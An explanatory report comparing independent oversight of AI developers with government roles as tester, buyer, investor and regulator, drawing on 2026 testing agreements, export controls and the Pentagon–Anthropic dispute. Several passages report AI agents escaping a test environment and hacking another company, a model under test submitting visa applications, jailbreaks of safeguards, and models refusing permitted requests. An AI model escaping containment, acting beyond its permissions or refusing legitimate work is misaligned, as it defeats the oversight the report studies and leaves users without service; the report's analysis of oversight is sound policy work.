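# Independent public oversight of AI developers, compared with government partnership and procurement

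## What independent oversight is, and the roles a government can play

Independent oversight of AI developers means that companies building advanced artificial intelligence are checked by outsiders they do not control. The developer must not pay the overseer at its own discretion, staff it, direct it or silence it, and the government of the day must not be able to overrule the overseer easily. Much of what governments do with AI companies falls outside that definition. Officials test new models with company researchers and buy AI services for ministries and armed forces, and in 2026 President Trump raised the idea of taking shares in the companies. People often call all of this oversight because it gives the state some view into the companies.

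### The developers, and what changed in 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the boundary at systems that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. All five, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the voluntary safety accord that Trump announced on 29 September 2026, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Chinese developers include DeepSeek. *‘The science is here’* (UN News, 2026) summarises the first report of a United Nations scientific panel, which found that American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose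 models. For most governments, then, the frontier developers are foreign companies. The panel also cited estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent.

People were asking for outside checks on AI developers before 2026, but events that year made the request harder to put off. In January Brundage and colleagues wrote that AI gets less rigorous third-party scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains. In June Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. In July the UN panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with capabilities. The same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked another AI company, as Fortune's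 *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) recounted. By September the heads of the largest laboratories were saying in public that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Yet in October Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, found no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

### Partner, buyer, investor, regulator

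Governments are the usual candidates for that job, and they already deal with the developers in several capacities. What changes hands differs in each.

| Role | The government gives | The developer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Research partner | Skilled testers and knowledge of threats | Early access to models, technical help |
| Buyer | Money and a prominent customer | A product or service on agreed terms |
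| Investor | Capital, or goodwill where the shares are a gift | Shares, and with them a part of future profits |
| Regulator | Permission to operate, under rules that also bind rivals | Compliance, information and, where the law provides, obedience to an order to stop |

A developer can withdraw from a research partnership, a sale or an investment, but it can escape a regulator's authority only by leaving the jurisdiction.

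An official's role strongly affects how they act. Suppose a developer called Corvane plans to release a new model in two weeks, and an official learns from a test that the model can guide an amateur, step by step, through an attack on a hospital's computer network.

If her office is Corvane's research partner, she takes the result to the company's safety team and helps them reproduce it. She wants the fault fixed, but she also wants Corvane to send her the next model, so she will think hard before she complains to anyone else. If she buys AI for the health ministry, she asks whether the version in her contract has the fault and presses for a repair or a lower price. Corvane's other customers are not her concern. If she manages a government shareholding, a late release costs her fund money this quarter, while a disaster could cost it far more later. She may well favour a delay, but would prefer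 to keep it out of public view.

The regulator's job is the only one that requires her to ask whether the release breaks a rule that applies to every developer. If it does, and the law gives her stop power (authority to prevent, delay or reverse the training, internal use or release of a model), she orders Corvane to hold the model, gives her reasons in writing and defends them in court if the company appeals.

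She is equally honest and skilled in each role, and the regulator's role is not always the most useful. Corvane's engineers might show a research partner things that its lawyers would keep from a regulator, and a large customer might get a repair within days that a regulator would need months to order. Problems start when one government holds several of these roles and nobody can tell which role led to a decision.

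Something like that happened in June 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, for offensive cyber operations. That same month, the Commerce Department cited undefined national security concerns in ordering the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether the government was acting as a regulator protecting the public or as a customer guarding a capability it wanted for itself.

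Shareholding, the newest of the four roles, would give a government another motive. It was still a proposal in the summer of 2026. In June, Trump said the federal government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, and Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In July, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give US sovereign funds 5 per cent of their equity.

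A government stake in AI companies is attractive because the public would own a share if AI makes a few of them enormously rich. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, pointed to the conflict with the government's role as regulator, and Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggested that the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, among other things. Even if everyone acts in good faith, a government that owns 5% of a company loses money whenever its own regulator delays a product. A proposal can't show whether officials would act on that loss.

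### The state is not the public

State oversight differs from public oversight, even when a government's only role is to regulate. In state oversight, officials with legal powers check what AI developers do. Public oversight requires that people outside the executive, such as voters, their representatives, journalists and independent researchers, can find out what companies and officials have decided and can contest it. For example, a confidential government test of an unreleased model may be excellent state oversight even if the public learns nothing from it.

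The distinction matters because so many of the decisions are not technical. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, described two deficits. Governments lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into workable rules for AI, while industry bodies that have the knowledge do not answer to citizens. How much economic disruption to accept in exchange for faster innovation is a question of values, and expertise does not entitle anyone to settle it for everybody else. (Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI at the time and Clark with Anthropic, which makes their admission about industry more interesting.)

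Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), an essay by a founding member of the board that reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, goes further and argues against trusting either companies or governments. It cites Anthropic, which in February 2026 largely dropped a pledge not to train or deploy models until adequate safety mechanisms were in place. It also cites the US Defense Department, which labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The essay concludes that the public needs several overlapping bodies independent of both companies and governments. That remedy is debatable, but the examples do show that a company can drop a promise when competitors press ahead, and that a government can use its power over a company for purposes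 other than safety.

### Accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition can be checked against facts and is narrower than common usage, in which "accountability" often means little more than good behaviour.

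Scholars have disputed whether the last element, the possibility of consequences, belongs in the definition. Bovens keeps it because it distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He counts fines, vetoes, forced resignations and ruined reputations as consequences. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who can only publish a critical report may still get results if parliament then pressures the minister.

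Neither transparency nor public consultation meets the test for accountability, though both are familiar substitutes for it. Transparency helps a forum do its work, but a company can publish a long safety document that no particular body has the job of examining. Public consultation takes place before a decision, whereas accountability involves reviewing what someone has already done.

Bovens wrote about European officials, so applying his scheme to private companies stretches it a little, but it fits well enough to be useful. In August 2026 US Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic about several cybersecurity incidents involving its models, and the company replied two weeks later. In a second letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) called the reply insufficient, saying that Anthropic had not released the logs he asked for and had not fully answered most of his questions. Casar, as the forum in Bovens's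 scheme, could ask questions and judge the answers. But a single legislator cannot compel an answer, and the only consequence he could immediately impose was embarrassment. This is a weak form of accountability, which would be stronger if a committee with power to compel evidence took up the matter.

### Independence, and how it fails

A forum does little to hold an actor to account if the actor controls it. An overseer of AI developers needs to be independent of both the company and the government of the day. Independence from one does not guarantee independence from the other, since an agency can be beyond the influence of a company's money and still drop a case because a minister calls.

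The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) compares regulators to referees and describes pressure on them from both government and industry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed 48 regulators in 26 countries, in fields such as energy, water, transport and communications. Undue influence can enter through budgets, staffing, the appointment of leaders and how a regulator makes decisions. None of the fields surveyed is much like AI, but these weak points seem to apply generally. For overseers of AI, the list should also include access and publication.

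The most obvious way to put pressure on an overseer is through money. A company can decline to renew an auditor's contract, and a finance ministry can cut a regulator's budget. Pressure can also act on staff, since an examiner may hope for a job at the company she examines, or a president may have the power to dismiss the head of her agency. Limited access is a subtler problem, because an overseer can be free to speak but have seen too little to say anything. When OpenAI engaged outside evaluators after the July incident, one of them, METR, said that its review would be brief and would cover a specific set of questions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* contrasted that review with a full investigation of root causes.

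An overseer is not independent if someone else can rewrite or reverse its conclusions, or if a contract or secrecy rule prevents it from publishing them. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information, usually under contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.

Legal form alone does not determine how independent a regulator is. The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016) observes that a regulator inside a ministry can be more independent than one in a separate body. A single safeguard is not enough either. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software whose failure could kill astronauts.

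The best-known way a regulator loses its independence from industry is regulatory capture, in which it comes to serve the industry it polices instead of the public. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's interest, through the industry's own intent and action. This last condition is deliberately strict, so a rule that happens to benefit large companies is not proof of capture. The benefit may be an accident or a by-product of a good rule.

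Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the whole arrangement. Diagnosing capture requires some measure of the public interest, and Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that statutes could supply one. In the United States, the frontier AI laws in force come mainly from a few states, so they still provide only a limited measure.

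### Five questions for any arrangement

Partnerships, contracts, regulators and private auditors look too different to compare by their names or their legal form. Five questions make the comparison possible.

1. What can the overseer see? It may have only published documents and the finished product, or it may also reach training records, staff and the models that a company uses in-house.
2. Who judges the findings? A test result settles little until somebody decides whether the risk is acceptable, and that somebody may be the developer.
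3. Who can stop the developer? Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it. An overseer with only the first half of that can warn and then watch.
4. What does the public learn? The answer covers bad results as well as good ones, and whether anyone outside learns that something has been withheld.
5. Who can dismiss or defund the overseer? If the company can, or a president can do it overnight, the other answers may not last. "Nobody" is a poor answer too, because the OECD warns that independence cannot come at the price of accountability, and the overseer also has to answer to someone.

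The members of Meta's Oversight Board, who include the Just Security essayist, review and decide individual cases after Meta has acted on them. Meta must follow these rulings. For example, it restored an anti-scam video from the Taiwanese authorities after the Board overturned the video's removal. Meta does not have to follow the Board's wider recommendations, but a Board committee tracks and publishes Meta's response to them. Meta chose many of the first members, and the Board now recruits its own.

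However, Meta still provides all the Board's money, through a trust. The essay maintains that this has not compromised the Board's independence. That may be right, but it is an insider's view, and the Board's independence would face a harder test if Meta ever wanted to stop paying.

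## Government as research partner: testing agreements and what they secure

Britain and the United States each run a government laboratory that tests frontier models with the developers' consent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory powers. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Neither laboratory can make a company hand over a model, so both depend on what developers choose to share.

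### From agreement to published result

A partnership starts with a written agreement, often a memorandum of understanding, which states how the parties intend to cooperate but normally has no legal force. The US laboratory signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and extended them in May 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the American agreements as voluntary and focused on national security, chiefly cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Effects on jobs or children fall outside that focus, even if they worry voters.

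The developer then gives the testers access to the model. An ordinary customer account is enough to check how the model behaves in public, but it reveals little about what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. Testers therefore want a version that refuses less and details of how the safeguards work, early enough for the results to matter. In April 2024, five months after developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit to government testing, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed the British government anything close to testing before release. No law required the others to share anything.

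Some of the tests measure dangerous abilities. AISI grades hacking tasks by the training a person would need to do them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that models completed apprentice-level tasks 50 per cent of the time on average, up from about 10 per cent in early 2024. In April 2026 AISI published a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result tells us less about how the model would perform against a well-defended company.

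Other tests check models' safeguards. AISI's staff look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer harmful requests across a whole field, and by the end of 2025 they had found one in every system they had tested. But the time an expert needed to find one rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

The testers report their findings to the developer in private. In September 2025, OpenAI described a case in which the US laboratory had found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and had combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the faults within one business day. Secrecy was right at that stage, because publishing an unrepaired fault would have helped attackers.

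Publication is the last step, if it happens at all. AISI did not name the two models in its jailbreak comparison, so readers can see that safeguards are improving but not which developer's safeguards took ten minutes to break.

AISI does this work with more than a hundred technical staff. CAISI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

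### The British memoranda

The UK government signed three memoranda with frontier AI developers in 2025. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* came first, in February, followed by the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* in July and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* in December. All three titles emphasize AI opportunities, and security research takes up a small part of each agreement.

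| | Anthropic, February | OpenAI, July | Google DeepMind, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Continued research with AISI on capabilities and risks | Possible information-sharing programme and joint safety research with AISI | "Priority technical access" for AISI to frontier models, joint research, exchange on signs of accelerating progress |
| Public services | AI tools to help citizens find government information and services | Uses across government, possibly including justice, defence and education | A possible "Gemini for Government" offer, and a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum |
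| Economy | Supply chains, support for start-ups and universities, data on how people use AI | Infrastructure, with a possible part in the government's AI Growth Zones for data centres | Automated laboratories, priority access for British scientists to the company's research tools |
| Terms | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding, 36 months, with a clause on conflicts of interest |

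None of these texts sets a number of days for testing before a release. They do not require AISI to publish its findings or the company to act on them, and they make no provision for a refusal. Google DeepMind's promise of priority access is the firmest of the three, but the text does not define "priority" or mention access before release.

The bundling is practical because AISI cannot compel anyone, and a large public sector in search of AI tools gives developers a reason to stay on good terms with the British government. But it also gives the department a stake in the developer's success. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported the Anthropic memorandum together with the institute's change of name, from "Safety" to "Security". The department has since chosen Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and Anthropic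 presented the job as building on the memorandum. In about a year, Anthropic had gone from research partner to supplier of the department that houses AISI, its tester.

The December memorandum with Google DeepMind seems to have been drafted with this difficulty in mind. Under its terms, taking part neither helps nor harms the company in competitions for contracts, and neither side intends to create an "organisational conflict of interest" in future purchases. These terms protect rival bidders but do not address the risk that a department relying on Gemini in schools and offices might be slow to publicise a bad AISI finding about it. There is no public evidence that AISI has ever softened a result for such a reason, but outsiders would struggle to find out because they do not see the private reports.

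Ministers said in 2024 that they would turn the voluntary testing arrangements into law and give the institute more independence from government. All three memoranda came later, and each still depends on the company's consent.

British access also depends on Washington, since most of the companies are American. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain on technology, the two governments agreed that their laboratories would work on measurement methods and exchange staff. The memorandum also promotes exports of chips, data centres and models, but it gives AISI no right of access to any American model. The events of June 2026 showed how much the lack of that right matters.

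### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities pushed the Trump administration towards a more formal testing system. Some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the event. PBS reported that he told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The May draft had offered the government up to 90 days with a new model. According to a Tech Policy Press comparison, the version Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days, and both versions ruled out compulsory licensing.

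The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals only with a model's abilities in cyberattack and defence. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
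2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. Developer and government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offers two days still meets the terms. The order also counts the days back from a release, so there is no start date if a company keeps its strongest model for its own use, though such a model could still escape, be stolen or do damage inside the company. The order sets no standard for an acceptable result and does not require results to be published. It does not name CAISSI. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work, and the Commerce Department takes part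 as a consultant through the institute that CAISSI belongs to.

Trump's order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licensing, preclearance or permitting system. This disclaimer covers only that section, and a later section preserves any authority that other laws already give agencies. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used some of that authority.

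### One release blocked, another limited

On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, the public Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. The order applied both inside the United States and abroad. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, as Tech Policy Press explained, so it switched both models off for everyone.

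In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior administration official blamed Anthropic for the controls. The official said that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic's response had damaged the government's trust. If the official was right, the warning that prompted the intervention came from other companies rather than a government laboratory.

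The department did not publish the directive, its reasons or its legal basis. According to Just Security, the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets officials privately "inform" a single company that it needs a licence. Officials had fairly regularly used these "inform" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* later reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter, and that it invoked the Act's provisions on emerging technologies and a section of the export regulations.

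It is doubtful whether those powers extend to a chatbot. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the usual theory requires the "release" of technology to a foreigner. A chatbot's customer receives answers while the model stays on the company's servers, and the bureau's view is that potential access alone is not a release. The department could have argued that particular answers contained controlled technology, but in its letter it did not identify any and put the licence requirement on the models themselves.

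The department removed the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 remained restricted (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributed the decision to security commitments from Anthropic. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) could not establish what the company had changed, but quoted Lutnick as writing that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Granting approval is the role of a licensing authority, and the president had said four weeks earlier that the government was not claiming that authority.

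The Anthropic controls were still in force when the government asked OpenAI to limit its launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned an open launch for 26 June but instead began with a preview for about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved these companies. OpenAI wrote instead that it had "shared" their participation with the government, and added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on about 8 July.

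In one month, the government blocked two models by legal order and held back a third by request. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its own case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI's managers had very likely thought about what happened to Anthropic two weeks before. But the company might have agreed anyway, because it had been briefing officials on its launch plans and wanted their support for a wider release.

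### The unpublished framework and the White House accord

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order, the export controls and the GPT-5.6 request together amount to licensing that no statute authorizes. The Center is a Democratic-aligned think tank and the article is harsh about Trump throughout, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects to the secrecy and discretion. It says that under rules outsiders cannot read, a president could delay one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which his family has invested, though it does not allege that this has happened.

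The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026) listed what remained unknown in *The Many Open Questions*, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing a model with foreign governments. The second question could determine how much access AISI gets. The June directive barred every foreign national from two models, which on its face included British government testers. A memorandum promising AISI priority access does little to secure that access while Washington forbids the developer to provide it.

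The accord of 29 September, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, instead relied on the companies to check themselves. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes four points centred on internal controls and independent audits. Government testers have no evident role in it. Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

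The task force soon took what it called its first "action", Gold (2026) reported on 13 October in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. It was responding to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. Two days later, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the group had formally adopted a charter.

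The accord had no dates until December. After a meeting with the task force, the six signatories each agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, all by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract. The dates are still an improvement on the September text, because they let a journalist check in January whether each company has an auditor. The value of the audits will depend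 on what the auditors may see and how the companies pay them.

### The case for partnership, and where it runs out

Partnership gives testers access that neither government can yet demand by law. They can work on an unreleased model and talk to the engineers who built its safeguards. They also bring knowledge that companies lack, some of it classified, especially about what hostile states and terrorists are trying to do. Partnership is also quick. It took OpenAI a day to fix the faults that testers found in ChatGPT Agent, but a regulator that found them would have had to open a case. The two parties can rewrite a test agreement in an afternoon, while legislation takes years to pass and may be outdated by then.

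Candour is the benefit of partnership that would be hardest to replace. As in the Corvane example, engineers may show a partner things that they would keep from a regulator. In September 2025 Anthropic described giving both laboratories access to prototypes of its safeguards, and it rebuilt part of its design after the laboratories got past them. A government that turned all testing into enforcement could lose this kind of cooperation.

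That argument holds only if testers play no part in punishing developers, and the June directive made it harder to believe that they will stay out of it. A developer that tells one part of the American government about a weakness now has to consider that another part may shut the product down. It might respond by sharing earlier, to avoid surprises, or by sharing less. There is too little evidence so far to tell which.

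The main strength of partnership is how much it lets an overseer see. A tester with access to an unreleased model sees far more than anyone relying on published documents. But the developer decides how much access to give and when, and the existing agreements focus on models and their safeguards. They give testers no general right to inspect training records or question staff.

The developer usually also decides whether the results are good enough. AISI can report that a jailbreak took seven hours, but the company decides whether that is long enough. The American government made that judgement itself twice in June, but it published no standard, so the next developer cannot know what result would pass.

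Neither laboratory has the power to stop a release. The Commerce Department used export law instead, which is poorly suited to the purpose. Export controls keep technology from foreigners, and American users lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A company that verified citizenship could have kept selling the same model, with the same fault, to all U.S. citizens. There is also little reason to expect a request to work on a developer that has less to fear from Washington or less to gain from it.

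The public learned more about American test results in 2024 than it does now. In late 2024 the two laboratories published joint reports on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. ABC News reported that by August 2026 members of Congress were asking CAISI why it had stopped publishing its reports. It still had not resumed in November. The Associated Press reporter compared this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles and shares the data with the public. Secrecy does not seem to be a condition of partnership, since companies have continued to work with AISI while it publishes results, provided it withholds details that would help an attacker.

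CAISSI's recent history also shows who can dismiss or defund the overseer. A new director took over in April 2026 and was out within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISSI six months earlier. In November two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office.

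Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the laboratory's findings to please the industry. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president might bring prominence and money to the laboratory, which has a budget of only $10 million a year. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the laboratory more funding and support. More money would buy better tests, but it would not make the laboratory independent of the officials who decide whether anyone sees the results. Britain's AISI has a larger budget and publishes steadily, but it too is part of a ministry, and no statute would prevent a minister from treating it the same way.

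## Government as buyer: what a contract can require and where it stops

Officials can use procurement, the process and rules by which governments buy goods and services, to set requirements for AI developers without waiting for a new law. A government customer can refuse to pay a developer that withholds access to its models, whereas a government laboratory has to ask for access. But the requirements depend on what the buyer wants, and in 2026 the US Defense Department wanted fewer restrictions on its AI. Its dispute with Anthropic is the fullest test so far of a government's power as a customer.

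### How a purchase becomes a rule

Suppose a health ministry wants to buy a Corvane model that summarises patients' records. It starts with a specification, for example that the model must mention a recorded drug allergy in at least 999 of every 1,000 test summaries. The contract makes that figure binding, and may also require Corvane to report serious failures within three days and announce any change of model. The ministry's staff then inspect the model by running the test before they accept it and again for each new version. If the model fails, the ministry needs a remedy, such as withholding payment or cancelling the contract.

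Corvane now has to meet a safety standard that no legislature passed. But without inspection, the ministry relies on Corvane's word that it complies, and if the penalty costs less than repairing the model, Corvane may pay it instead.

A large customer can inspect a developer thoroughly. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the Pentagon checked Anthropic and its model, Claude. Officials vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it for use, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those tests.

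The remedy depends heavily on the type of agreement. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard clauses and a dispute procedure. Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the government has powers under these contracts an ordinary customer lacks. It can order changes or end the contract for its own convenience. A contractor that objects must normally keep working and bring a claim later under the Contract Disputes Act, usually for money.

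An "other transaction" agreement falls outside that rulebook and outside the Contract Disputes Act. The parties can adopt the standard dispute procedure but do not have to, and they have termination rights only if they negotiated them. This freedom is useful for prototypes, because nobody yet knows exactly what the government is buying. It also means an outsider who has not read the agreement cannot tell whether a limit on a model's use is enforceable.

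Sometimes the developer is not the government's contractor. The Pentagon also uses Claude through the Maven Smart System, a military platform run by the software company Palantir. Limits on that use may be set in a commercial agreement between Palantir and Anthropic, to which the government is not a party.

### The Anthropic dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year "other transaction" agreement worth up to $200 million to develop AI for the department. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations. It ruled out two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without a human decision.

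In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. According to Judge Lin, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

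On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's position general policy. As Tillipman recounts, his strategy memo gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which it buys AI services. He also told it to use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". That wording seems to cover the safeguards built into the model as well as the terms of the contract.

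Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second that they cannot do without it.

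Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that needed to phase it out up to six months. Hegseth then barred all military contractors, suppliers and partners from doing any business with Anthropic. On its face, his order prevented these firms from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

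A later four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated 2 March, gave the reasons for the designation, and Hegseth signed it the next day. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Within weeks the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying it.

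### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael had warned in his memorandum of hidden "backdoors" and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a war. By August the government accepted that Anthropic had no such access to a deployed model, and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It still said it could not trust the company, citing Anthropic's hostility in the press.

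Much of the case concerned whether the Pentagon was reacting to what Anthropic said or to what it refused to sign. The government argued that a silent refusal would have created the same risk, and that although Amodei had been writing about AI safety for years, it acted only after the refusal. The point about timing is fair, but Judge Lin answered that the same restrictions had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude and raised the company's clearances. She found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by seeking "to make a public example out of Anthropic". She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

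The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other law, had been more deferential from the start. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The judges worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

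The government said in a filing that both rulings can stand because the two designations are distinct actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). That explanation works as a matter of law, but the judges also took different views of the same conduct.

The California record is strong evidence against the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle. It is weaker evidence against the worry that a model might refuse an order because of its training. In a milder case in 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The Pentagon can test for refusals before it deploys a model, though no test covers every situation. But any developer's model could refuse an order,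 so this risk is a weak reason to single out Anthropic.

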